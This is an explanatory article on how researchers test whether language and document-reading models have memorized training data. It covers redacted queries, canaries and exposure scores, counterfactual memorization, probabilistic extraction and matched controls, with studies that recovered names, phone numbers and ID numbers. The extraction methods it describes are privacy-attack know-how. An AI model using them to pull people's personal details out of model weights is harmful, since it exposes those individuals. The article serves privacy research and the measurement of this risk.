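# How language models reveal training data that is missing from the prompt

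## What does it mean for a model to reveal something the prompt does not contain?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, called its training data, and the model can sometimes reproduce passages from that collection. If the training data included a complete document, the model may be able to fill in a detail that someone has removed from a copy, such as a name, a phone number or a serial number. It can do this even though the detail is not in the prompt, which is the text that the user submits.

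*Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (Pinto, Rauschmayr et al., 2024) describes such a case in models that answer questions about scanned documents. One training record consisted of a page with a person's details on it, a question about one of those details, and the correct answer. The researchers blanked out the answer on the page, then gave the page and the original question to a model called Donut. Donut answered correctly, although the answer occurred only once in a training set of about 40,000 examples. A redacted query is a prompt like this one, built from a training example with the sensitive part removed or masked. Whoever submits one must already have an incomplete copy of the record, which limits who could use the method and against whom.

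### How a model arrives at an answer

Models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which the most probable token after "once upon a" is "time". These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts.

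Training changes the weights so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Grammar, spelling and common facts lower the loss on millions of texts at once. A phone number is different. No rule of English predicts its digits, so the loss on them mostly falls only if the weights come to carry something about that particular number. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the "optimal" solution to this training task would be to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training data, a prefix being the text that comes before the predicted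 part.

Developers usually train in stages. Pretraining runs over a huge general collection, much of it from the web, and produces an all-purpose model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. For a chatbot this dataset often consists of pairs: an input, such as a user's message, and a training target, the reply that the model should learn to give. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, write the fine-tuning loss as

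L(θ; x, y) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with x for the input and y for the target. Only the target's tokens count towards the loss. The input still matters, because the model predicts the target from it. In one of their artificial training records, the input is a rough email with the sender's name, the sender's address and a four-digit code that the researchers have blanked out. The target is a polished version of the same email with the code in full. Since the code is arbitrary, the model can predict it well only by associating it with something else in that email.

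The weights stay fixed after training, and the model generates text one token at a time. The software adds each new token to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt always leads to the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, sometimes from a shortlist of the most likely candidates. This choice affects what a tester observes. If the true next digit of a phone number has a probability of 0.3 and a wrong digit has 0.4, greedy decoding will never produce the true digit, while sampling will produce it about three times in ten.

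### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's GPT models had memorized its articles. People on different sides of the dispute used "memorized" to mean different things, which Cooper and Grimmelmann set out to distinguish. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation happens when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user deliberately prompts the model for the copy and gets it. Memorization is a property of the weights, fixed when training ends, and regurgitation or extraction may or may not follow.

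OpenAI publicly replied to the lawsuit that the newspaper had misused the system, perhaps by instructing the model to regurgitate text. The economist Tyler Cowen made the same point more mockingly, saying that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert the number into text, you can find today's lead article on it. On this view, the copying happens in the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model, unlike a toothpick, encodes features of its training texts and can encode a memorized text. A redacted query bears directly on this dispute. If the prompt contains everything except one phone number, which nobody could work out from the rest, then a model that produces the number got it from its weights or from a very lucky guess.

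A model can memorize text that cannot practically be extracted. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to passages from books in its training data with those it assigns to comparable text outside it. For some books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was enough to indicate memorization. No realistic number of attempts would produce such a passage, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that the model has not memorized it.

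Definitions from copyright disputes fit long passages better than single details. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's usual minimum for an extraction claim as 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. A surname or phone number is far shorter, so a broader definition of memorization is more useful for such details. Under this definition, memorization is information in the model's weights about a particular training text, beyond what the model could infer from other data. Extraction then means getting the model to output that memorized text through prompting, even if it is only a few digits long.

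### Copying, inference and recall

A model can correctly answer a question about someone's record by copying the answer from the prompt, inferring it, or recalling it from training data, so a correct answer alone is not evidence of memorization.

A model can copy an answer that appears anywhere in the prompt. As Cooper notes, a good chatbot will repeat the opening line of a Harry Potter novel if the prompt contains the line and an instruction to repeat it, so the repetition is not evidence that the line was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues ran this test at scale on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model repeated both sets at the same rate. Redacting the prompt rules out copying only if it removes every copy of the answer. Pinto and colleagues used text-recognition software to find and blank out answers,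 but it sometimes left a copy on the page.

Inference combines clues in the prompt with general knowledge. Many organisations build email addresses from first names and surnames, so a name and an employer may be enough to produce a correct address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, manually examined cases where a model had completed a phone number correctly. In many of them the prompt already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed by one or two. Sometimes the only clue is that an answer is common. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* gives the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", a likely continuation whether or not that sentence was in the training data.

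Some of what a model reveals beyond the prompt is general knowledge. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes a street address in San Francisco with 94107, a correct zip code for the city. The zip code comes from training, not the prompt, but if it appears on many web pages, generating it does not expose any particular document. Carlini and colleagues distinguish such cases by counting the training documents that contain a string. They call a string *k*-eidetic memorized if the model can be prompted to generate it and it appears in at most *k* training documents, however often it recurs within each. A common zip code has a large *k*, while a private person's phone number may have a *k* of 1. The smaller *k* is, the more likely the memorization is to be unintended and harmful.

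The remaining possibility, and the one that matters here, is recall, where the model gives the right answer because a particular text was in its training data. Recall is hard to distinguish from inference in a single output. Testers need a control, a comparable text that was not in the training data, to see how often the model answers correctly without memorization.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the reported leakage of personal data (names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details) is really recall. Luo and colleagues think very little of it is. When they set aside prompts that overlapped heavily with the answer, the success rate fell to near zero in all 32 languages they tested. But their largest model has 13 billion parameters, and memorization tends to grow with model size, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

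### Leaks from the prompt and from retrieved documents

A chatbot can also disclose things that were never in its training data. Applications often add earlier conversation, stored notes about the user, or documents fetched by a search tool to the prompt alongside the user's latest message. If a detail from one of these appears in the output, the model has copied or inferred it from the prompt. *InferPriv* (2026) studies this type of leak by having assistants built on GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet 5.5 draft replies using stored memories about a user, then checking whether a recipient who sees only the reply could infer something sensitive. The memories reach the model through its context, so the results are weak evidence about what the weights hold.

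The two kinds of leak can look the same from the outside. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches the web, uncovered the name of a person's pet cat, a common kind of answer to password-recovery questions. The tool found the name in a comment hidden in a web page's code, but someone who saw only the answer might think the model had recalled it from training. Deleting the comment would stop the tool from finding the name there, but deleting a page does not remove its text from a model that has already memorized it.

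Mireshghallah and Li also think that researchers have focused too much on memorization. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either memorization of training data or cryptographic protection of users' chats. Less than 8% dealt with leaks by software agents or the use of models to deduce or gather facts about people. Their argument about priorities is fair, but it doesn't show how often models recall training data.

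### The first demonstrations

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a model of about 600,000 parameters to predict the next character. The model was much too small to store the whole collection, yet when the researchers entered the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, it completed the number. They had stopped training before the model's performance on unseen text began to worsen, so excessive training could not explain the result. They called such a planted record a canary and devised a score called exposure, which measures how highly a model ranks the true secret among all candidate secrets.

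The prevailing view was that a large model trained on ordinary web pages would not retain the details of real people. Such models made so few passes over so much text that they did nearly as well on new text as on their training data, and most people took this as a sign that they had memorized little. GPT-2's training loss, for example, was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text.

Two years later, Carlini and colleagues tested that view on GPT-2. They generated 600,000 samples, used statistical measures to select 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that 604 contained memorized training text. Of these, 32 included contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. Although the gap in average loss was small, one output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all accurate.

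The details were already public, since the person had posted them as contact information for a software project, but the model could make them appear in a different setting. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, Google's account of the work, reports that the team asked the person's permission before publishing and masked the details. Carlini adds that many of the personal details the team extracted appeared in only one document, but in most of these cases the document repeated them several times.

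In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers let the model produce text and searched through the results without targeting anyone. A redacted query instead starts from a known record and tries to recover the missing part. Targeted recall still occurs in 2026 models. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, gave Qwen3.5-397B the names of 200 people from the public email archive of the energy company Enron and excluded addresses that follow an obvious pattern. The model produced 5% of the correct addresses, and 13.5% after further training on unrelated facts.

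## How can a tester tell recall from a good guess?

To tell whether a model recalled a missing phone number or guessed it, a tester has to estimate how well the model would have done without the document in its training data. The tester can either train another model without the document or test the same model on comparable material it never saw. Most measures in use are variations on these two comparisons, and they differ greatly in how much compute they need.

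### Training with and without the document

Counterfactual memorization is the most direct measure. Vitaly Feldman devised it in 2020 for models that sort examples into categories, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it to text. For a training example x, the score is

mem(x) = E[M(f, x) | x in training] − E[M(f, x) | x not in training]

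where f is a trained model, M measures how well it does on x, and E is an average over many training runs. If M is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the chance of a right answer with the example in training minus the chance without it. Say that models restore a common surname 90% of the time if they trained on the document and 85% of the time if they did not. The score is 0.05, and nearly all of the success is guesswork. A phone number that they restore 60% of the time with the document and never without it scores 0.60.

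The averages are necessary because training is partly random, so two models can differ on a single document by luck. Training a new set of models for every document would take far too much computation. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving every model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document. They measured M as the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. The models had only 112 million parameters, and using this method on a large commercial model would still mean training it hundreds of times.

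The scores separated common text from rare text fairly well. News items about stock options, written from a template, scored about 0.04, because models that had not trained on a particular item had trained on many like it. A report about the suspension of a Texas student scored 0.28. Unusual texts, such as an announcement in capital letters and a recipe laid out as a list, scored near 0.6. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not learn them. All the models went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual for a large model, so the results are better evidence of which texts are prone to memorization than of how much memorization occurs in practice.

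Counterfactual memorization can miss personal data that appears on several pages. If someone's phone number is on five web pages, removing one hardly changes the model's answer, so each page gets a low score even though the model may well reveal the number. To test for the number itself, a tester would have to remove all five pages together.

A tester can instead train just two models, which takes less compute. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) built pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on an ordinary English collection, and its twin trained on the same collection with extra biographies, book passages and test questions added. The researchers randomly assigned each extra text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the extra texts so that these counts would be accurate. If only the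 twin can supply a detail from a biography, the insertion is the likely reason. The texts inserted zero times also serve as controls within the same model.

With one pair, a tester can't tell whether a small difference on a single text is luck, but random assignment makes the average over many texts informative. The method works only for texts that someone chose before training began, so a tester can't use it to settle whether a finished commercial model has memorized a particular person's record.

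### Ranking the secret among its alternatives

Testers who plant the secret themselves need only one model. Carlini and colleagues compared the probability of each planted secret with the probabilities of others of the same form. They point out that any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data, so a secret's probability alone would be misleading. In one test, they planted a sentence containing a random nine-digit number, then ranked possible numbers by the probability that the model assigned to them. The planted number ranked first, and the next number, which differed from it by one digit, was about 15 times less likely.

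Exposure turns this rank into a score in bits:

exposure = log₂ |Y| − log₂ r

Here |Y| is the number of candidates and r is the rank of the true secret. The table below gives values for a four-digit code, which has 10,000 candidates. The last column is the chance that a code would rank at least this high if it were not in the training data.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits | Chance without memorization |
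|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.97 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 50% |

The last column follows from how testers choose the code. If they draw it at random, a model that has never seen it is equally likely to put it at any rank, so the other 9,999 codes serve as controls. But a street address in the prompt makes some area codes much more likely than others, so a real phone number could rank high through inference alone. To avoid this, the tester would have to limit the candidates to numbers that fit the prompt equally well. Scores for different kinds of secret are not directly comparable, because the maximum depends on the number of candidates and is 29.9 bits for a nine-digit number.

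A rank of 1 does not guarantee that the model will output the code, so Schwarzschild and colleagues measure the two separately. Suppose the true code is 2893 and has a probability of 5%, while every other code has a small fraction of 1%. The true code ranks first. But if all codes starting with 2 have a combined probability of 6%, the thousand codes starting with 7 have a combined probability of 20%, and no other first digit is more likely, greedy decoding picks 7 and can no longer reach the true code. The model may also be more likely to write something that isn't a code, which the ranking leaves out. High exposure is evidence that the weights hold information about the secret, and it can reveal traces too weak to affect the output, but it doesn't measure how easily a user could extract the secret.

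### Completing the rest of a passage

Ordinary documents rarely come with a neat list of alternatives. The standard test for them, which researchers call discoverable extraction, splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The tester enters the prefix and lets the model continue by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extractable if the output matches the suffix exactly:

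greedy(prefix) = suffix

The test takes little compute, and developers often report the resulting rate when they release a model, but its yes-or-no result can depend on a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token was only the model's second choice, so the output diverged from the suffix and never returned to it. When the researchers instead sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix in one attempt.

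Probabilistic extraction uses this chance, p_z, as the measurement. To calculate it, the tester runs the true passage through the model once and multiplies together the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. The chance of producing the suffix at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so reaching a chance of at least p takes

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

attempts. For the Pythia example, four attempts give a better than even chance and 17 give 95%. This matters for personal data because someone who gets several candidate phone numbers out of a model can often check which one is real by other means.

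The choice of measure can change the result a great deal. Pythia 2.8B had a greedy extraction rate of 1.3% on 10,000 emails from the Enron archive, which was in its training data. The rate levelled off at 9.04% with enough attempts. But the greedy rate can be too high for a user with few attempts, because matching it takes about 170 attempts per passage if success means a 99.9% chance of getting the passage. The measure can also change which of two models appears to leak more. Pythia 1B appeared to leak more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling.

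Exact matching can miss a single leaked detail. A model can get a person's phone number right and still fail because it punctuates the next line differently. Exact matching can also mistake a guess for recall, because a model that gets hundreds of thousands of attempts may eventually produce text that was not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues checked for this using 10,000 unseen emails from a 2007 spam collection. They counted an email as a hit if the model had a 90% chance of success within 500,000 attempts. By that standard, 0.3% of the spam emails were hits, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The gap suggests that most of the Enron matches were memorization. But spam and office email are different kinds of writing, and one may be easier to predict, so the 0.3% is only a rough guide to how many Enron matches were guesses.

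### Matched controls

Cooper and colleagues argue that controls should decide which results count as memorization, not just serve as a loose check afterwards. For example, when given a "repeat after me" prompt that contained the passage itself, OLMo 2 32B Instruct repeated 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of unseen ones. A tester who tried only the training passages could report this copying as a very high extraction rate. The 2020 GPT-2 study had already described this loophole in its own definition and addressed it by using only short prompts.

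Other tests have subtler versions of the same problem. In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and four co-authors proposed that a model has memorized a text if a computer search can find a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues ran a version of this test, with a somewhat looser criterion, on Llama 2 13B. The model passed for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but passing the test is not evidence that it did.

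A matched control is a text from the same kind of source as the text being tested (the candidate), with the same format and length. The tester uses the same type of prompt and the same scoring for both. Copying, instruction-following and predictability then raise the controls' scores along with the candidate's. For a redacted query, the candidate might be a staff web page with a phone number blanked out, and the controls might be similar pages that went online after the model's training data ended. The score would be the probability the model gives to the true number on each page.

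The conformal test, a standard statistical method, converts these scores into a decision. With N controls, it assigns the candidate a p-value of

p̂ = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α in advance and claims memorization only if the p-value p̂ is at most α. With 999 controls and α = 1%, this means that no more than nine controls can score at least as high as the candidate, since (1 + 9)/1,000 = 1%. The candidate must therefore score strictly higher than the tenth-highest control.

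If the model had never seen the candidate, the candidate's score would come from the same distribution as the controls' scores. It would be equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it would land in the top ten 1% of the time. The number of controls limits how strict a tester can be. With only 50 controls, even a candidate that ranks above them all has a p-value of 1/51, or about 2%, so no result could support a claim at the 1% level.

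The guarantee is an average over the sets of controls a tester might have drawn. In their experiments, Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 controls and a target rate of 0.1%, so the threshold was the fifth-highest control score. They calculate that the true false-positive rate would exceed this target for 44% of possible control sets, but would be no more than 0.18% for 95% of possible sets. The guarantee also applies to one candidate at a time. A tester who tries 1,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should expect about ten false positives. To keep the risk of any false positives among 5,000 candidates down to 0.1%, a tester would need about five million controls.

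### How many apparent hits are guesses?

Cooper and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue by greedy decoding. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, which it can't have memorized. The control rate is the false-positive floor. It is 24% of the training rate, so predictability alone would account for about a quarter of the apparent hits, though the test can't identify which ones.

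For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% rests on a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. Long exact matches are rarer than short ones but are much stronger evidence of recall. Long endings also gave stronger evidence when the researchers scored endings by probability and allowed 0.1% false positives. A 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false positives, they found memorization in 1.06% of the short endings and 2.64% of the long ones.

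Phone numbers and codes can be good evidence of recall even though they are short, because false positives come from predictability, and length is only a rough guide to that. The next ten tokens of an encyclopedia entry are often easy to guess, while a model with no information about a random four-digit code will be right about once in 10,000 tries. Surnames and cities fall in between, so a test on surnames needs controls that also have surnames missing, from documents where the rest of the text makes the surname about as easy to guess.

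Good controls can be hard to find. Arthur Conan Doyle wrote his last Sherlock Holmes story long before any language model's training cutoff, so the nearest available control is another author's detective fiction. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidate, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce more false positives than its stated rate. Recent pages that quote older ones can make the threshold too high, so the test misses memorized text. Among the 5,000 Wikipedia controls, 12 contained text from before the cutoff, and some of these had very high scores. Removing the 12 raised the measured memorization rate for 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

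The model may still have memorized a candidate that fails the test. All 5,000 earlier Wikipedia passages were in the training data, and most of them failed. Some may have left no trace in the model, while others may have left one that a different prompt would reveal. A candidate can also fail because its controls are so easy to predict. With a threshold of 0.95, a 10-token ending with a probability of 0.9 does not count, even if its probability is that high because of memorization. The test limits false alarms but not misses, so its rates are lower bounds. A company can't use a failed test to show that its model has retained nothing about a person.

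### Can a model complete text that it never saw?

Each of these comparisons needs text that was not in the training data, and it is not always obvious which text qualifies. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens whose second half the model could reproduce exactly when given the first half. They deleted those passages and trained a new model from scratch. When they repeated this with models of several sizes, the new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted passages without having trained on those exact passages.

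When the researchers used a stricter deletion, removing any text that shared a run of just five tokens with one of the passages, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers also searched the original data for text similar to a random handful of the passages that had survived deletion, and found a near-duplicate every time. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion experiment on another model, OLMo-2-1B, and reports that many of the passages the model had memorized were software licences and other boilerplate, text that exists in many slightly different copies.

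In another experiment, Liu and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts, including a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for instance by replacing about half of the tokens with random ones. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief fine-tuning on the copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original post word for word. The researchers conclude that matching runs of tokens is a poor way to define what was in the training data.

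Cooper and colleagues read this work as claiming that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, and they reject that claim. They count a near-duplicate of a training text as training text because the model has seen the content. They argue that a model that completes a deleted passage after training on a near-copy has memorized it, so the result is not a counterexample. They add that problems with one extraction procedure do not undermine a claim based on a different procedure with proper controls.

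The two papers, which share an author in Percy Liang, hardly disagree about the facts. Liu and colleagues traced the surviving passages to near-duplicates and simple patterns, and they report a high overlap between what a model completes and what was in its training data. Their argument was about the definition of "in the training data", and it was narrower than the claim Cooper and colleagues attack. The reply is convincing on the deleted passages but less so on the damaged copies. A text with half of its tokens replaced is not a near-duplicate by any ordinary measure, but the copies together clearly gave the model the original.

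For a redacted query, the practical risk is that a tester searches the training data for a phone number and misses it because it appears there in a different format, such as with brackets or a country code. The tester would then use the record as a control even though the model was trained on the number. A correct answer would look like a lucky guess, and its high score would raise the threshold for every genuine candidate.

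## What happens when the answer is erased from a document and the question is asked again?

When someone erases the answer from a scanned page and asks the question again, a model usually gets it wrong. For a small share of the pages in its training data, it still answers correctly. Pinto and colleagues measured that share in 2024, using a second model that had not been trained on the same pages to estimate how many of the correct answers were guesses.

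### Erasing the answer from a scanned page

The pages came from DocVQA, a public dataset of letters, advertisements, reports, tickets and other industrial documents, with questions and answers about each. Every answer appears on its page, so a model only has to find and read it, and a tester can remove it by covering a few words. If the questions required arithmetic or outside knowledge, the tester would find it much harder to tell which parts of the page revealed the answer.

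The researchers tested three models that read a page directly as an image. Donut, the smallest, has 176 million parameters and was pretrained on synthetic documents. Pix2Struct comes in versions with 282 million and 1.3 billion parameters and was pretrained on web pages. PaLI-3 has 5 billion parameters and was pretrained on a much broader range of images and text from the web. The researchers fine-tuned each model on DocVQA and used its loss on held-out examples to decide when to stop, to avoid overtraining.

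The researchers used the dataset's text-recognition output to locate every occurrence of an answer and covered each one with a white box. Because the software sometimes missed a copy, they drew about 5,400 answers at random, from roughly 1,200 pages, and checked each by hand. They discarded cases where a copy was still visible or where the rest of the page made the answer easy to work out, such as a missing number in a sequence or the total of a list of values. The remaining 4,654 served as canaries. These were ordinary training records, unlike the random codes in other canary tests, and many contained personal data.

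Write I for the page, Q for the question, a for the answer and I⁻ᵃ for the page with the answer removed. The answer is extractable from this partial context if the model f still produces it:

f(I⁻ᵃ, Q) = a

This definition covers guesses and inferences as well as recall. For example, a model that has trained on many invoices from one company may name the company on a new invoice with the name missing, because the layout and logo are the same. To separate these cases, the researchers fine-tuned a second model of the same type on DocVQA without the canaries. They counted an answer as memorized if the first model produced it and the second did not. The second model did no worse on new documents, so a general difference in ability can't explain why it failed to produce those answers.

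Two models can still differ by luck. As a check, the researchers adapted counterfactual memorization to erased pages:

M_E = P[f(I⁻ᵃ, Q) = a | canary in training] − P[f(I⁻ᵃ, Q) = a | canary not in training]

The researchers estimated these probabilities for Donut and the smaller Pix2Struct by training on 50 random splits of the data, with each canary included in 25 splits and left out of the other 25. They also added the two probabilities to get a simplicity score. If 20 of the 25 models in each group recover a page number, it has a memorization score of 0 and a simplicity score of 1.6. An answer that no model recovers scores 0 on both.

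The check largely supported the simpler count. Answers that the comparison model could also produce had low memorization scores. For most of the answers counted as memorized, the two scores were nearly equal, which means models almost never recovered them without training on the canary. But the memorization scores ranged from 0 to 1, so for some of these answers, only a few of the training runs produced a model that recovered them.

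### How many answers the models had memorized

At its highest image resolution, Donut had memorized 63 of the 4,654 answers, or 1.4%. As the researchers lowered the resolution, the count rose to 109, then 168, and finally 756, or 16%. They argue that because a blurred page is hard to read, training reduces the loss by storing answers instead. Developers may lower the resolution to save computing power, since fine-tuning Donut at full resolution takes 64 A100 processors for a day. Lower resolution also makes the model worse at reading new documents.

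Some of the memorized answers were personal data that appeared only once in the training set, mostly people's names, places such as travel destinations, and serial numbers of tickets or products. Both Donut and Pix2Struct revealed such details even at their highest resolutions.

The comparison models also got some answers right. For Donut and Pix2Struct, these were mainly page, table and figure numbers, and the names of organisations that recur in the dataset. PaLI-3's comparison model could also infer the meaning of an acronym from the topic of the page, or supply a property of a chemical or a fact of geography. At PaLI-3's highest resolution, most of its right answers came from such general knowledge, and none of the answers it had memorized were personal data. Without the comparison model, a tester might have reported many of the general-knowledge answers as leaks.

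Pinto and colleagues suggest that PaLI-3 relies less on memorization because of its broader pretraining. PaLI-3 was also the best at reading new documents, scoring 87.6 on DocVQA's standard measure, compared with 76.6 for the best Pix2Struct and 67.5 for the best Donut. The explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in size and design, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of pretraining. It also measures only the memorization added by fine-tuning. PaLI-3 and its comparison model had the same pretraining, so if the pretraining data included some of these public pages, an answer memorized from them would look like general knowledge.

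### Which part of the prompt brings the answer back?

The researchers then removed or changed parts of the prompt to see what the models depended on. The table shows how many answers the models could still recover.

| Page | Question | Donut | Pix2Struct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the answer erased | From training | 63 | About 94 |
| Original, with all text erased | From training | 26 | 27 |
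| From an unrelated document | From training | 4 | 21 |
| Original, with the answer erased | Unrelated | 0 | 0 |

With all the text removed from a page, models could still recover some answers from its layout, logos and pictures. Most of the personal data in these answers occurred more than six times in the training set. For details that occurred only once, the surrounding text seems to be an important part of the cue.

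When the document was replaced with an unrelated page, Donut still produced 4 of the answers and Pix2Struct 21. A few were sensitive, including names, area codes and dates of issue that occurred at most twice in training, so the question alone is occasionally enough to recover such data. The test may understate how often this happens, because when recall fails these models typically read out some other part of the page, and an unrelated page contains plenty of wrong answers. The researchers also tried plain images with nothing to read but recovered no answers, perhaps because such images are so unlike the training data.

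Rewording the question sharply reduced recall, though Donut and Pix2Struct still revealed several personal details that occurred only once. The researchers used another language model, PaLM 2, to reword the questions, for instance by asking for a street name and city instead of an address. Changing the image reduced recall less. Changes in brightness had fairly little effect, while rotating the page by 5 or 10 degrees or shifting it had more.

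In the last row of the table, the model received the right page with a question that the page could not answer. It never responded with an answer to one of the page's own training questions. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the question plays a larger part in recall than the image does. The rewording results support this conclusion, but the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model would have had to ignore the question to reveal the stored answer, and its training rewarded answering the question.

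The balance may differ in other document models. *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models* (2024) used direct access to the weights of two other model types to reconstruct fields from their fine-tuning documents, and found that layout and image both contributed to memorization.

### Identity documents with nothing to read

A follow-up study found much higher rates with identity documents. In *Beyond Visual Evidence*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to extract names, dates and document numbers from identity cards, passports and driving licences. Each model made 15 passes through 5,000 documents. The researchers then gave each model the usual instruction to extract the fields, but with images that contained no text. They counted a leak when the output matched at least two of three private fields (family name, given name and document number) from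 the same training identity.

For models trained on one dataset of identity cards and passports, the rate of exact matches was 83.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 21.5% for xGen-Phi3 and 18.9% for Idefics2. LLaVA-1.5 returned the same few people repeatedly, so its rate is not the share of people in its training data that it had memorized. In one test, 1,000 unrelated photographs produced a leak 95.5% of the time, but the leaks contained only 32 different identities. Cropped faces from identity documents produced 55. A user could therefore obtain someone's details but had little control over whose.

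The main results do not include a comparison model that never saw the records, and some matches on common names could be chance. But Xu and colleagues also used a stricter count that required both the exact given name and the exact document number. LLaVA-1.5 produced such a match for 64.2% of the images, with 62 distinct pairs. A document number is hard to guess, so most of these matches are probably recall. Looser matching is less trustworthy. On driving licences, LLaVA-1.5 had a leak rate of 91.0% when fields needed to be only 80% similar, and 0.4% when they had to be identical. Many of the near-matches may just have followed the usual format of a licence number.

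### Replacing the answer in a text passage

Researchers working with plain text have more often replaced the answer than erased it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained Google's language model T5 to answer questions from a passage found by a search system. At test time, they replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one example, they changed the passage so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered that the United States fought Germany.

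They restricted the test to questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s is how often it gives the substitute, so other answers don't affect the ratio. Models trained on Natural Questions, a large set of general questions, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion for questions seen in training or similar to them. It also rose when the training passages were less likely to contain the answer, much as Donut memorized more when it could not read the page.

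These results are weak evidence that a model remembers a particular record. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% for questions from the training set, 27.1% for new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% for new questions whose answers had not. Training on the exact question made little difference if the answer had appeared in training, although some of the new questions closely resembled training questions. The model may also keep the original answer because of pretraining or because the substitute is implausible. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name or place, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

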